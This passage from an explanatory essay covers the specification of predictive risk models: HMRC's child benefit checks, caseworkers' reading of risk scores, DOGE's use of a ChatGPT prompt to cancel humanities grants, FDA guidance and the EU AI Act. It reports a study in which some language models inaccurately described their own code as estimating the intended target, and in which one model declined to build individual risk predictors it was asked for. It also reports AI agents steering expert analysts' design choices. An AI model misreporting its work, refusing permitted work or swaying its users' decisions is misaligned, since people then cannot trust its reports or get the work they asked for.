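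HMRC started with 50 new enquiries a week. By late July it had opened almost 4,100 and closed about 650, and in almost half of the closed enquiries the family was ineligible. Marks compares this favourably with the first rollout's 39%, but the rates aren't directly comparable because the new one leaves out people whom the payroll check removed in advance. The closest figure for the first rollout is 51%, so the families who receive a letter may be no more likely to be ineligible than before. The early results may also be too low, as they were in 2025. The clearest improvement is that most eligible families should now keep their payments while they reply.

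This protection costs the government little. HMRC estimated that the first rollout saved £60 million, or roughly £6,300 for each ineligible claim. At current rates, paying 9,300 ineligible families for four more weeks would have cost about £1 million if each had one child and £1.7 million if each had two. Almost all the savings came from finding out that families had left rather than from stopping their payments before asking.

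HMRC had expected to save £128 million in the first year. Marks now expects the scheme to save less than the original forecast of about £350 million over five years, and proposes to make up some of the difference by searching a longer period of travel history, with safeguards. That would be a new procedure, so neither the pilot's 61% nor the first rollout's 39% would measure how well it works.

### How caseworkers read a score

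HMRC told the auditors that its staff, not an automated system, decided to stop each payment. But staff stopped the payment in all 23,794 cases because the procedure called for it. In other agencies, staff see a score and may decide how to act on it, so its practical meaning depends on how they read it.

*How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?* (Eiermann, Fitzpatrick and colleagues, 2026) reports on an experiment in Douglas County, Colorado. The county's tool resembles Allegheny County's and gives a score from 1 to 20 for the risk that a child will be removed from home within two years. Teams of caseworkers met to decide which reports of maltreatment to investigate, and the county randomly assigned some teams to see the score. Those teams were supposed to open it after an initial discussion and consider it before making a final decision. The researchers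 analysed transcripts of 41 meetings, covering 207 reports.

When the score matched the team's view, caseworkers noted this and moved on. The researchers never saw anyone question such a score. Mid-range scores frustrated caseworkers because they still had to choose whether to investigate. One caseworker called a 12 "a very neutral number", and another described middle scores as "useless".

The scale doesn't run evenly from safe to dangerous, so a 12 isn't neutral. Children who scored below 9 had less than a 5% chance of removal, and even those who scored 20 had only a 35% chance. The screen displayed these percentages beside the score, but the caseworkers discussed only the score. The researchers found no sign that they had agreed on a level of risk above which they would investigate. By the threshold rule, a 35% risk justifies an investigation if missing a child in danger is at least 1.9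 times as bad as investigating a family needlessly. At 5%, it would have to be at least 19 times as bad. These ratios are rough because removal is only a proxy for danger, but the caseworkers could have used them to interpret a middle score.

When the score conflicted with their judgement, caseworkers usually looked for faults in the tool. They suggested that it gave too much weight to a family's history or to risk factors such as alcohol, and that it had too little information about the family's circumstances. In one case they declined to investigate despite a score of 19, saying that the concerns were in the past and the agency had already looked into them. A high score changed the decision in only two cases. In one, the team reconsidered an allegation of physical abuse that it had been about to set aside, because the score was 16. In the other, the team responded to a score of 20 by alerting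 colleagues who were already handling the child's case.

Some of the caseworkers' objections were sound. The tool did not use the current allegation, so a child with a fresh injury and no history could get a low score. A caseworker who had read the report was right to give that injury more weight than the score. But the caseworkers questioned only the scores they disagreed with, and some of their objections were based on mistakes. Several assumed that a parent's criminal record had raised a score, although the tool did not use criminal records. The county had given them three hours of training, and some admitted they had not read the materials.

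Eiermann and colleagues found no significant association between the scores and the teams' decisions, but the estimate is imprecise because there were so few reports. Ten extra points on the scale could have cut the odds of an investigation by more than half or raised them by about 80%. The recordings also come from one county, soon after the tool was introduced there, and the caseworkers knew researchers were watching. The study can't show whether the caseworkers would have made better decisions by following the score.

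A larger experiment suggests that scores can improve decisions. *Predictive Risk Scores in the Public Sector* (Baron, Ghosh and Lombardo, 2026) reports a randomised evaluation of 4,752 child referrals in Northampton County, where supervisors received a score alongside the usual case records. Access to the score led to more foster-care placements and services for the children at highest predicted risk, with little change for the others. It also reduced later referrals for maltreatment, and the researchers found no evidence that it widened racial disparities. The supervisors in Northampton County were handling investigations, while the teams in Colorado were choosing which reports to investigate, so the same kind of score may be more useful at one stage than another. In both places, mid-range scores had little influence.

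Officials can also use a score to defend a decision they have other reasons to make. *Assessing the Risks of Risk Assessments* (2025) draws on interviews with judges in four large American criminal courts, who invoked risk scores selectively in pretrial hearings to justify punitive conditions. The judges faced heavy caseloads, public scrutiny and a legal requirement to impose the least restrictive conditions, and the scores helped them manage these conflicting pressures. If a court recorded only the score and the outcome, it would be hard to tell whether the score had changed the judge's mind or had been used to justify a decision made for other reasons.

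## Putting the question to a language model

Anyone who doubts a risk score can find out which recorded outcome it estimates, but a language model can assess a case without any such outcome. Developers train language models, such as those behind ChatGPT, on vast amounts of text and then train them further to follow written instructions. An official can paste in a document, type a question about it and get an answer in seconds, without supplying past cases or labels. The official still has to specify the problem, but does so in the prompt, the text given to the model.

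### The prompt as a specification

A trained predictor estimates E[Y | X = x], and the agency's records show what Y was. A language model instead gives a probability to each possible reply a, given a question q and some material x:

P(a | q, x)

A language model receives a question and some material, and returns a likely reply. This setup includes no recorded outcome. The question replaces the target variable because it names the construct. The material corresponds to the features, and the replies that the prompt permits correspond to the values a label can take. If the question contains an undefined term, the reply depends on how people used that term in the model's training text and on what the developer trained the model to do.

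This causes little trouble when a question's terms have a settled meaning, as when asking whether a document mentions Los Angeles, but "diversity, equity and inclusion" (DEI) has no settled meaning. One real proposal was to digitise African-American newspapers from mid-twentieth-century California. Whether it "relates to DEI" depends on what the person asking means by the term.

| What the question might mean | Answer for the newspaper project |
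|---|---|
| Is its subject a minority community? | Yes |
| Does it choose staff or participants by race? | Nothing in the description suggests so |
| Does it train people in an organisation's diversity policy? | No |

A bare "yes" does not reveal which of these questions the model answered. Its meaning may also change when someone switches models or rewords the prompt. *What Prompts Don't Say* (Yang et al., 2025, cited in *When Do LLMs Model the Right Target?*) found that language models can often infer requirements that a prompt leaves out, but do so less consistently when the model or the prompt changes.

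### One question about a thousand grants

The National Endowment for the Humanities (NEH) is an American federal agency that funds work in history, literature, philosophy and related fields. In early April 2025, the government cancelled more than 1,400 of its grants, worth over $100 million. A federal district court ruled on the cancellations on 7 May 2026, and its ruling, McMahon's *Opinion and Order Granting Plaintiffs’ Motion for Summary Judgment*, reconstructs the process from emails, spreadsheets and sworn testimony.

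On 20 January 2025, the president ordered agencies to end DEI programmes and grants as far as the law allowed, and to identify grantees that had received money to "provide or advance" such programmes. NEH staff reviewed the grants awarded since January 2021 and rated each one's connection with DEI, environmental justice and "gender ideology" as low, medium, high or not applicable. They did not cancel any grants as part of this review.

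In March, Justin Fox and Nate Cavanaugh of the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), a new cost-cutting body in the president's executive office, began a second review. Neither had administered grants or assessed humanities projects. Fox had already searched the grant descriptions for words such as "tribal", "immigrants" and "gay". He then gave descriptions to ChatGPT with a standard question: "Does the following relate at all to DEI?" He asked for a factual reply of under 120 characters, starting with "Yes." or "No." followed by a brief explanation. The ruling is inconsistent about whether he used ChatGPT for every grant or only for those that staff had marked not applicable.

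Fox did not define DEI in the prompt, and testified that he was unsure how ChatGPT understood it. The president's order concerned money to provide or advance DEI programmes, and the staff had rated how far each grant promoted DEI. Fox asked only whether a grant related to DEI. A history of the boarding schools to which the government sent Native American children may well relate to diversity, but it does not run or promote a diversity programme. The construct in the prompt was therefore much broader than the one in the order. CarCorp had similarly moved from lead quality to a credit score, though no shortage of data forced the change here.

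The words "at all" also removed the differences of degree that the staff had recorded. A slight connection and a close one should both produce a "yes", so nobody could use the answers to find the most closely connected grants. The prompt also did not allow an answer such as "unclear" when the description was too short to tell.

The descriptions were short, and Fox and Cavanaugh did not read the applications, the agency's assessments or the projects' websites. In one description, a whaling museum promised an "inclusive" exhibition around a full-size whale skeleton. ChatGPT replied that this matched DEI principles. It also answered "yes" for the restoration of a Dutch colonial house in Albany, and for old recordings of the Boston Pops orchestra, on the grounds that sharing cultural heritage promotes inclusion. For a history of how the plastics industry influenced building codes, the explanation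 summarised the project and added "#DEI" without connecting the two.

Two projects about veterans help show what the question meant in practice. One planned discussions of Chinese American veterans' experiences, and ChatGPT answered "yes" because the project would recognise their contributions. The other invited veterans and other people in West Texas to discuss war literature, and ChatGPT answered "no" because the project "focuses on veterans". Both projects focused on veterans, so in this pair the answer seems to have depended on whether the description named an ethnic group.

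McMahon suggested that ChatGPT might have inferred from the repeated requests that the users wanted reasons to call grants DEI, and supplied them. This is possible, but nobody tested it, and the answer about West Texas shows that ChatGPT did not always say yes. The wording of the prompt is a simpler explanation for many of the odd results, because almost any project about people and their past relates to diversity or inclusion if a weak enough connection counts.

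### What DOGE did with the answers

Fox copied ChatGPT's answers and explanations into spreadsheets, combined them with the staff ratings and sent the lists to the agency's acting chairman, Michael McDonald. Nobody told McDonald that the explanations came from ChatGPT. On 1 April, he wrote to Fox that projects should keep their funding if the explanation showed no DEI component. Fox and Cavanaugh rejected this. McDonald later said under oath that one explanation, for a project to digitise books with movable flaps, "mischaracterizes the grant".

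Cavanaugh testified that a grant related to DEI could not go on the list of grants to keep. The government could not point to any case in which Fox had read an explanation, disagreed with it and spared the grant, so a "yes" was close to an automatic decision.

A "no" had much less effect on whether a grant was cancelled. According to the ruling, DOGE's cancellation lists contained about 1,477 grants, and about 40 others survived. DOGE had identified 1,057 of the cancelled grants as related to DEI, so it cancelled about 420 without that label. If none of the survivors had the label, about 40 of 460 unlabelled grants survived, or fewer than one in ten. McDonald testified that the aim was to start again with "a clean slate", as far as possible.

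These figures suggest that DOGE might have cancelled many of the 1,057 grants regardless of ChatGPT's answers. If so, the answers served mainly as written justification, much like the risk scores that some judges cite for conditions they already want to impose. The court still found that the DEI label was the sole basis for cancelling those grants. It had good evidence, since the label was the only recorded reason for each cancellation, but that evidence cannot show what DOGE would have done without the label.

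### Who is responsible for the classification

Scholarly associations, the Authors Guild and several grantees sued. The government's first official record of the decision contained 27 documents, none of which mentioned ChatGPT. After the court ordered a fuller record, the government handed over about 3,700 more. The American Historical Association's *Major Update in our NEH Lawsuit* (2026) reports that the association and its co-plaintiffs asked for judgment on 6 March, after records and sworn testimony had revealed DOGE's role.

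The government argued that if anyone had classified grants by viewpoint, it was ChatGPT. It said Fox had used the tool only to bring out the context in which a grant might relate to DEI. McMahon rejected the distinction and called ChatGPT "the Government's chosen instrument". DOGE had selected the tool, written the prompt, set the criterion and adopted the answers, so the classifications were the government's own. Fox had also done nothing to stop ChatGPT from treating race as a sign of DEI.

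The court held that the cancellations violated constitutional protections of free speech and equal treatment, and that DOGE had no legal authority to make them. It ordered the government to rescind the notices but did not order it to pay the grants immediately. A district court's decision does not bind other judges, but the reasoning about responsibility would apply to any agency that writes a question and acts on the answers, whichever model it uses.

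A better prompt would have prevented some of the strangest results. If the prompt had included a definition of DEI and the full applications, and had asked for a graded answer, DOGE might have left the whaling museum and the orchestra off its DEI list. But a better prompt would not have made the cancellations lawful. The court said it did not matter whether a grant actually concerned DEI, because the government may not withdraw a grant over the viewpoint it believes the work expresses.

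The question also had little to do with the goals the government gave in court, which included rewarding merit and reducing waste, because a project's relation to DEI measures neither. The law that created the agency directs it to support work that reflects the country's diversity, including the culture of minority and tribal communities. Even accurate answers to Fox's question would therefore have marked for cancellation some of the work Congress had asked the agency to fund.

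### Asking a language model to build the predictor

Analysts also use language models to write the code for ordinary predictive models. The analyst may name the outcome column and the purpose, and leave the choice of training records to the language model. That choice can change what the predictive model estimates, even when the outcome column stays the same.

In *When Do LLMs Model the Right Target?*, published in November 2026, Jennifer Zhang and Amanda Coston tested whether language models choose the right target when past decisions have affected the recorded outcomes. The three settings were calls to a child-welfare hotline, enrolment in a care-management programme for patients, and job training. In each, the decision-maker needed the expected outcome without the intervention, E[Y(0) | X]. A model's code passed if it used a sound method for estimating this, such as training only on people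 who had not received the intervention.

The researchers tested 11 models from OpenAI and Anthropic, six in August 2026 and five newer ones in September. Each request contained a task, a description of the data and ten example rows. The requests came in seven versions with different guidance. One added nothing. Three described the decision in plain language, with the target left implicit, stated briefly or spelled out. Another gave the target as a formula with the main assumption, another told the model which records to use, and the last combined the formula, the assumption and the instruction about records. The researchers sent each model every version 30 times for each of four datasets, two of them for child welfare. This produced 840 responses per model and 9,240 in total.

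The table gives the share of responses whose code estimated the right target. The plain description is the version that left the target implicit.

| Guidance in the request | Models | Child welfare | Health care | Employment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Older six | 0% | 0% | 20% |
| None | Newer five | 23% | 2% | 78% |
| Plain description of the decision | Older six | 51% | 57% | 51% |
| Plain description of the decision | Newer five | 100% | 99% | 99% |
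| Formula, assumption and records to use | Older six | 99% | 100% | 99% |
| Formula, assumption and records to use | Newer five | 100% | 100% | 100% |

The child-welfare request without guidance was for a model of re-referral that would help identify children at high risk and inform future screening. According to the data description, investigated families were referred for services such as counselling and home visits. A careful analyst could have inferred from this that the services might lower the recorded risk.

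The newer models differed greatly in how often they gave correct child-welfare responses. Of the 34 correct responses, 24 came from Claude Opus 5.5 and 7 from Claude Fable 5.1. The other three models produced 3 in 90 attempts. The average of 23% alone would therefore give an analyst a poor idea of what to expect from any one model.

The employment results probably overstate the models' ability. The data came from a job-training study that researchers in causal methods have used for decades, and Zhang and Coston suspect that the models had seen this literature in training. They had renamed variables and altered numbers to make the data harder to recognise, but the models still named source datasets or related research in some responses. The health data also came from a famous study, by Obermeyer and colleagues, and the models did badly there. That study is known for its proxy, not for decision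 dependency, so remembering it would have helped less.

The same mistake would also do more damage in some settings than in others. In the researchers' synthetic child-welfare data, the agency investigated about 51% of cases. The average risk of re-referral was 30% without an investigation and 10% with one. If investigations had been unrelated to risk, a predictor trained on all the records would estimate the average risk at about 20%, a third below the 30% that the screener needs. In the health data, under 1% of patients were in the programme, so including them would change most estimates very little. The 2% success rate in health care is therefore less alarming than it looks, unless the programme's patients are concentrated among those with the highest scores.

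### How much the plain description gave away

Newer models wrote correct code in 448 of 450 responses when the request described the decision in ordinary words, so an analyst may not need formal notation to get the right method from these models. But the description contained a strong hint. The child-welfare version said that investigated families might receive services, that outcomes might differ as a result, and that screening could have "protective effects". It also said that the model could learn from the screening decision, but that the finished predictor must not require it as an input because screeners would see the score before making that decision.

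Someone who can write that paragraph has already noticed the problem. The experiment shows that newer models can write suitable code for a known problem. The results without guidance better indicate what will happen when an analyst has not noticed the problem.

Older models did not always use the hint, and the extra text sometimes made their mistakes harder to spot. Across the three plain-language versions, 8.1% of their responses presented the code as estimating the intended target when it did something else, or described the code inaccurately, compared with 3.8% without guidance. One response described its predictor as ranking cases by the risk of re-referral if the agency did not investigate, but its code trained on investigated and uninvestigated cases together. The request had described that target in detail, so the response could repeat the description without implementing it. Only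 2 of 1,350 responses from newer models had this problem.

### Warnings that the code ignores

Many responses from the newer models explained the problem correctly but left it in the code. Without guidance, this happened in 57% of child-welfare responses, 40% of health responses and 14% of employment responses. One employment response trained a model on everyone's earnings, even though it explained that the predictions reflected the historical mix of people with and without job training and did not estimate what people would earn without it.

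Such a response can reasonably be defended, because it supplied the requested model of a named column and disclosed the model's limits. Of the 86 child-welfare responses that named the problem without fixing it, 63 said that their code did not estimate the outcome without an intervention. In health care, 25 of 60 such responses said so, and in employment all 21 did. An analyst who read these warnings could ask for a correction. But the agency will run the code, and the warning is in the explanation, so a caseworker who later sees a score of 12 will probably never see what the response said the score left out.

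By contrast, when the prompt specified exactly which records to use, nearly all the code was right, but only 21% of the newer models' correct responses and 2% of the older models' named any assumption that the method needs. Correct code will still give the wrong risk if ignorability fails, and an analyst who isn't told about that assumption may not think to check it.

The language model Claude Opus 4.8 scored the responses fairly reliably. In the main check on newer models, its verdict on the code matched an author's in 104 of 105 cases. But nobody ran the code, so a passing response might still contain bugs or predict badly. The study also tested only one difficulty. In the health setting, code could pass by estimating what a patient would cost without the programme, even though this doesn't address the gap between cost and need.

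The child-welfare percentages also exclude 44 responses from older models that did not supply a predictor for individual children. All but one came from GPT-5.6 Sol. These responses raised concerns about ranking children and families, and the ones from GPT-5.6 Sol offered code for overall statistics instead, such as re-referral rates by screening decision. Deciding whether to score individuals at all is a legitimate part of specifying the problem, as Wisconsin's experience with its dropout scores suggests, though an agency might find such responses unhelpful.

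### Whether an expert would catch the mistake

A randomised study from Anthropic, cited by Zhang and Coston, casts doubt on whether trained analysts would correct a poor choice of target. In *Who's Aligned to Whom?*, Herdağdelen, Joren and Tamkin (2026) gave expert analysts AI agents with randomly assigned preferences about how to design an analysis. Across choices of outcome measure, method of comparison, population and data weighting, the analysts chose the option their agent favoured in 86% of cases. For the outcome measure alone, 92% of the analysts chose the one their agent favoured.

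Because the preferences were random, the analysts cannot have agreed so often merely because the agents knew better. Some agreement would still happen by chance. Suppose each choice had two options, and the agent was equally likely to favour either. An analyst who ignored the agent would match it half the time. If a share s of choices simply followed the agent and the rest ignored it, then

s + (1 − s)/2 = 0.86

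which gives s = 0.72. On these assumptions, the agent would have settled nearly three-quarters of the choices. With more than two options, chance agreement would be rarer and the agent's influence greater. The result does not show that the analysts' final designs were bad, since several options may have been defensible. It does suggest that an expert's approval is weak evidence that the expert would have chosen the same outcome independently.

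Agents given the same question can also disagree with one another. *When Do LLMs Model the Right Target?* describes an experiment from *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset* (Bertran, Fogliato and Wu, 2026) in which AI agents tested the same hypothesis on the same data, with the estimand fixed in advance, and reached different conclusions. Changing the model, or the kind of analyst the prompt told it to act as, changed which conclusions were common, even among analyses that passed a check of their methods. Two agencies with identical records could therefore adopt different designs because they subscribe to different services, and their analysts might approve both.

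### Writing the request and checking the code

Zhang and Coston recommend stating the target in the request, both in words and as a formula, along with the assumptions that connect it to the recorded data. For a child-welfare hotline, the target in words is a child's risk of harm if the agency does not investigate. If re-referral is an acceptable proxy for harm, and the records satisfy ignorability and overlap, the formula is E[Y | X, T = 0]. Writing both versions makes it clear that the data measure re-referral as a proxy for harm.

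The request should also identify the outcome column, the decision column and the features known before the decision, and explain how the decision can affect the outcome. It should specify which records to train on and give the reason, which is as important as the instruction because it lets the analyst judge whether the method's assumption is believable in that county or hospital.

The analyst should read the code separately from the explanation and check which column the code predicts, which records it keeps, whether it weights them, and how it handles the decision when it scores a new case. In the child-welfare example, a line that selects only uninvestigated cases before training is much better evidence that the scores show risk without an investigation than a sentence claiming that they do. The guidelines also call for a plan to assess the possible harms of using the predictor, since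 correct code doesn't establish that an agency ought to use the predictor.

These recommendations are reasonable given the experiment, but Zhang and Coston have not tested them with working analysts. Newer models did almost as well with a plain description as with a full formula, so the formula may be most useful to the analyst. Writing it requires the analyst to choose a target before an agent suggests one.

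## Recording the question and testing the model against it

If a team writes down its question before building a model, colleagues can check later changes against that question. HMRC could have used such a record when it altered the data, the form and the order of the checks after its child benefit pilot. American drug regulators recommend a written statement of what a model is for, and EU law will require one for many systems. Researchers have also developed ways to test whether a model matches its stated purpose.

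### The drug regulator's seven steps

*Considerations for the Use of Artificial Intelligence to Support Regulatory Decision-Making* (2025) is draft guidance from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), the US drug regulator, for companies that use AI to produce evidence about a drug's safety, effectiveness or quality. It does not cover drug discovery or office work such as drafting documents. FDA wants companies to establish a model's credibility, which it defines as trust, supported by evidence, in the model's performance for a particular context of use, so no model is credible in general.

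| Step | What the company does |
|---|---|
| 1. Question of interest | States the specific question, decision or concern that the model addresses |
| 2. Context of use | Describes what the model predicts, how people will use the output and what other evidence they will use with it |
| 3. Model risk | Rates how much the answer depends on the model and how serious a wrong decision would be |
| 4. Plan | Chooses the evidence needed to show that the model is credible for this use, in proportion to the risk |
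| 5. Execution | Carries out the plan |
| 6. Report | Records the results and any departures from the plan |
| 7. Adequacy | Decides whether the model is good enough for this use |

FDA illustrates the first three steps with an invented Drug A, which can cause a life-threatening reaction. In earlier trials, every participant stayed in hospital for 24 hours after taking it, but the results showed some were at low risk. The company now wants to send such participants home, so its question of interest is who is at low enough risk to go. In the context of use, a model will estimate each person's risk from laboratory results and other facts recorded before the dose, and that estimate alone will determine who stays.

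Model risk combines model influence, which is the weight of the model's output relative to the other evidence, and decision consequence, which is the harm that could follow from a wrong answer. Both are high for Drug A, so the model risk is high. FDA tells companies to rate the consequence from the question alone, without considering how they will use the model. Having a doctor check each case would therefore lower the model's influence but not the consequence.

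The plan in step 4 describes the model, its training data and how the labels were established. The company should test the model on independent data, for instance from a different trial, and explain why those data suit the context of use. If people will make decisions with the model's help, FDA recommends testing the people and the model together. Testing the model alone would miss behavior like that of the Colorado caseworkers who questioned only the scores they disagreed with.

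FDA encourages companies to discuss the plan with the agency before carrying it out. If the evidence is too weak, the company can, under step 7, add other evidence so that less depends on the model, collect more data, test more rigorously, add safeguards or change the modelling method. It can also revise the context of use or abandon it.

In the draft, FDA asks how the company established its labels and what biases the model may have, but does not explicitly ask at any step whether earlier decisions changed the recorded outcomes. In the Drug A example, all the earlier participants were in hospital, where staff could treat a reaction at once. If the company trained its model to predict deaths, the records would understate the danger of going home. The model should instead predict the reaction itself, which monitoring probably doesn't prevent.

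### When the model decides alone

In FDA's other example, a camera system checks the fill level of every vial of an injectable Drug B. A wrong volume could lead to medication errors, so the decision consequence is high. But staff also measure the volume in a sample of vials from each batch, so the model's influence is low. The last row of the table applies FDA's method to the same camera system without the sampling.

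| Model | Other evidence | Influence | Consequence | Model risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drug A, who can go home | None | High | High | High |
| Drug B, vial volume | Staff measure a sample from each batch | Low | High | Medium |
| Drug B, vial volume | None | High | High | High |

FDA expects stricter performance standards and more detailed documents for high-risk models than for low-risk ones. It gives no figures, but a calculation for Drug A shows how large the difference could be. Suppose the company has to show, with 95% confidence, that fewer than 1 in 1,000 of the people it sends home will have the reaction. If it tests the model on n people rated low-risk and none of them has a reaction, the highest rate r that remains plausible satisfies

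(1 − r)ⁿ = 0.05

For r = 0.001, n is about 2,995. Suppose a doctor also examines everyone the model rates low-risk, and keeps in hospital nine in ten of those who would have a reaction. Then even if 1 in 100 of the people the model rates low-risk would have a reaction, only about 1 in 1,000 of those sent home will. For r = 0.01, n is about 299, so the company needs about a tenth as much evidence for the same model. But it would also have to show that doctors catch nine in ten, and a doctor who has already seen a low score may catch far fewer.

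Sampling may also protect patients less than FDA's "low" rating for influence implies. A sample will reveal that a machine has underfilled a whole batch, but if 1 vial in 1,000 is underfilled, a sample of 50 has only a 5% chance of including one. The manufacturer therefore depends almost entirely on the camera to catch isolated faults.

### Still a draft

FDA has not finalized the guidance. Its list of drug guidances issued in 2026, which runs to 20 October, contains no final version, and its web page *Artificial Intelligence for Drug Development* still describes the guidance as a draft. Even a final version would not bind companies, which could use another approach that satisfies the law. The draft does draw on considerable experience, as FDA had reviewed over 300 submissions with AI components, according to its notice announcing the draft.

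In January 2026, FDA and the European Medicines Agency jointly issued ten principles for AI in drug development, as Al-Faruque (2026) reported in *EMA, FDA issue joint AI guiding principles for drug developers*. One of the principles is a ["clear context of use"]. Senior departures have since made the pace of FDA's work on AI uncertain, according to Bilodeau (2026), in *The FDA was all in on AI. Will that change?*

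### Intended purpose in EU law

The EU's AI Act, which regulates AI systems according to their risk, defines a system's intended purpose as the use the provider intends, including the specific context and conditions of use. The provider is, roughly, the organisation that develops the system and supplies it or puts it into service under its own name. The definition covers what the provider says in its instructions, technical documents, advertising and sales statements. A company therefore can't call its product a general analytics tool in the manual while selling it to welfare offices as a way to decide who gets benefits.

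A system's intended purpose largely determines whether it counts as high-risk. Annex III of the Act lists high-risk uses, such as assessing people's eligibility for public benefits or evaluating job applicants. Other systems are high-risk because they are regulated products or safety components of them. A model that estimates household income would fall under Annex III if a welfare office used it to decide who qualifies for help, but not if a transport department used it to plan bus routes.

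A system with a listed use is not classed as high-risk if it poses no significant risk, for example because it performs only a narrow procedural task. This exception never applies to a system that profiles people, which means automatically processing personal data to evaluate things like their health, behaviour or finances. Most individual risk scores do this, so a welfare office could not avoid the rules by describing its score as advice.

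The Act can also place models that use the same method in different categories. Its preamble states that systems intended for administrative proceedings by tax authorities should not count as high-risk law-enforcement systems, so a model that selects tax returns for audit may be subject to lighter requirements than one that assesses welfare claims.

For high-risk systems, the provider must manage risks and achieve accuracy suited to the intended purpose. It must also examine its assumptions about what the data "are supposed to measure and represent". A developer that used health spending as a proxy for health need would have to address that choice, but the assumption could still be false after it was written down.

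An organisation that gives a high-risk purpose to a system that was not high-risk legally becomes its provider and takes on these duties. A council that bought the income model to plan bus routes and then used it to decide benefit claims would have to meet the provider's obligations. The original supplier would have to cooperate, unless it had clearly ruled out such a change. Giving a new purpose to a system that is already high-risk can also make the organisation its provider, because the change can count as a substantial modification.

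The duties for high-risk systems do not apply yet because the EU postponed them through an amending law that took effect on 27 July 2026, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. Data Protection Report (2026) gives the new dates and notes that the duty on staff knowledge of AI already applies. AKOS, a Slovenian regulator, describes the new bans.

| Rule | Applies from |
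|---|---|
| Bans on practices such as social scoring | 2 February 2025 |
| Duty to support staff's knowledge of AI | 2 February 2025, amended in 2026 |
| Bans on AI that generates intimate images without consent or child sexual abuse material | 2 December 2026 |
| Duties for high-risk uses listed in Annex III | 2 December 2027 |
| Duties for high-risk AI in regulated products | 2 August 2028 |

Until December 2027, a public body that buys a scoring system may have to use its contract to get a precise statement of purpose. Precision matters because a vague purpose, such as "supporting decisions about families", would cover several uses that need different evidence.

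### Agreement with several reasonable outcomes

Once the purpose is on record, a developer can test whether the model's scores predict several outcomes that each fit that purpose. Unlike in the earlier comparison of candidate targets, the developer keeps one model and changes only the outcome used to test it.

*Falsifying Discriminant Validity of Predictive Algorithms* (Coston, 2026) gives an example from American law schools. A school wants to admit applicants who will succeed, but success has no single measure. Coston trained a model on admission test scores and undergraduate grades to predict whether a student would earn above-median first-year grades. The model had an AUC of 0.63 for that outcome, 0.65 for overall law school grades and 0.76 for passing the bar exam, which lawyers must pass to practise. The score therefore reflects more than first-year marking.

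Agreement between outcomes is weaker evidence when the outcomes share a flaw. Grades and bar results may both depend on which law school a student attended, but a school needs to know how an applicant would do at that school. Coston acknowledges that the analysis does not correct for this. An admissions office would also lack grades for the applicants it rejected.

### An outcome the model should not predict

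The same scores had an AUC of 0.89 for whether a student was White, higher than for any of the three measures of success, although race was not among the features. The AUC for gender was 0.50, no better than chance.

If past inequality affects both test scores and later grades, some connection with race is expected and would not by itself make the model invalid. Coston therefore proposes a relative test, in which the developer names an impermissible outcome, one the model should not be predicting, and checks whether the model predicts the permissible outcomes better than that one. This tests discriminant validity, one of the seven kinds of validity that Jacobs and Wallach describe.

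The test begins by calibrating the scores separately for each outcome on a set of cases kept for the purpose. A score built to predict grades is not a probability of being White, but a simple formula can convert it into one. The developer then measures the error, or loss, for each person and outcome. One option is log loss:

L = −ln(probability given to what actually happened)

If the calibrated score gives a student an 80% chance of passing the bar exam, the loss is 0.22 if the student passes and 1.61 if not. With one permissible outcome, the developer calculates the difference for each person:

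Δ = L(impermissible) − L(permissible)

The null hypothesis is that the average of Δ is zero or less, meaning that the model predicts the impermissible outcome at least as well. The model passes only if the data give strong evidence against this. A failure is inconclusive, because the model may be at fault or the sample may be too small. The developer therefore has to provide evidence for the model, and a small test set won't help it pass.

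When there are several permissible outcomes, the developer ranks all of each person's losses, giving 1 to the best-predicted outcome. If the losses were interchangeable, an impermissible outcome ranked alongside three permissible ones would have an average rank of 2.5. The developer shuffles each person's losses many times to see how often chance alone would produce an average rank as high as the real one.

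Coston applied the test to the law school model and to COMPAS, the commercial reoffending score, with re-arrest as the permissible outcome for COMPAS.

| Score | Impermissible outcome | Finding | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Law school | Gender | Worst-predicted of four outcomes for 45.7% of students, best for 2.4% | Passes |
| Law school | Race | Best-predicted of four outcomes for 91% of students | Does not pass |
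| COMPAS | Being under 25 | p-value close to 1 | Does not pass |
| COMPAS | Race | p-value of 0.0255, against a cutoff of 0.025 | Narrowly does not pass |

The cutoff for COMPAS was 0.025 instead of the usual 0.05 because Coston tested two hypotheses, which makes it more likely that at least one passes by chance. A result so close to the cutoff is weak evidence either way.

Coston also tried a law school model designed to hide race. The model did not pass the test for race, even though its scores had a correlation of only 0.10 with race, lower than with any measure of success. A simple comparison of correlations would have suggested that the method had worked.

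These failures need careful interpretation because log loss depends on how common an outcome is. In the law school data, 93% of students were White, and about half had first-year grades above the median. After calibration, a score containing no information would give every student a 93% chance of being White and a 50% chance of above-median grades. Its average log loss would be 0.25 for race and 0.69 for grades, so this useless score would seem to predict race much better than grades.

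The same problem can produce an undeserved pass. If the permissible outcome happens to 5% of people, a list of random numbers will have an average loss of about 0.20 for it and 0.69 for a trait that half of them share. With enough cases, the random numbers would pass. Calibration does not remove this difference, though Coston presents it as a way to keep base rates from distorting the comparison. A developer could instead compare how much of the original uncertainty the score removes:

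1 − L / L₀

L is the average loss, and L₀ is the average loss from predicting the overall rate for everyone. Random numbers remove almost none of that loss for any outcome, so they would have no advantage.

AUC doesn't depend on how common an outcome is, so 0.89 is still good evidence that the law school score follows race closely. The COMPAS result for age is less clear because the AUCs were almost equal, at 0.70 for re-arrest and 0.69 for being under 25.

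The test also covers only the suspicions that someone thinks to name. It could have shown that a health algorithm predicted spending better than illness, but only if the developers had listed spending as something the algorithm should not predict. As Coston points out, a model can also pass the test while predicting a poor proxy such as re-arrest.

### Questions to ask before building

*A Validity Perspective on Evaluating the Justified Use of Data-driven Decision-making Algorithms* (Coston, Kawakami and colleagues, 2023) offers a broader check: a set of questions, drawn from measurement theory, about whether a predictive task is legitimate and whether the data are suitable for it. The questions are meant to make a team discuss these matters and record its answers.

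A team working through these concerns for the law school would ask whether grades capture the success the school cares about, and whether they depend on earlier decisions, such as which school admitted the student. It would ask whether future applicants resemble the students in the records, and whether test scores mean the same thing for applicants who could afford coaching and those who could not. It would also ask whether the school should be predicting success at all.

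FDA's first step assumes that a model will address the question of interest. The validity questions allow for the conclusion that no model should, so they are most useful before an organisation has spent money on one. Because the questions have no pass mark, a team that wants to proceed can answer them generously, so someone outside the team should review the answers.

### Amsterdam's live test

Amsterdam specified a welfare model, known as Smart Check, with unusual care, tested it on live applications and then abandoned it. Lighthouse Reports, MIT Technology Review and the Dutch newspaper Trouw (2025) reconstructed the project.

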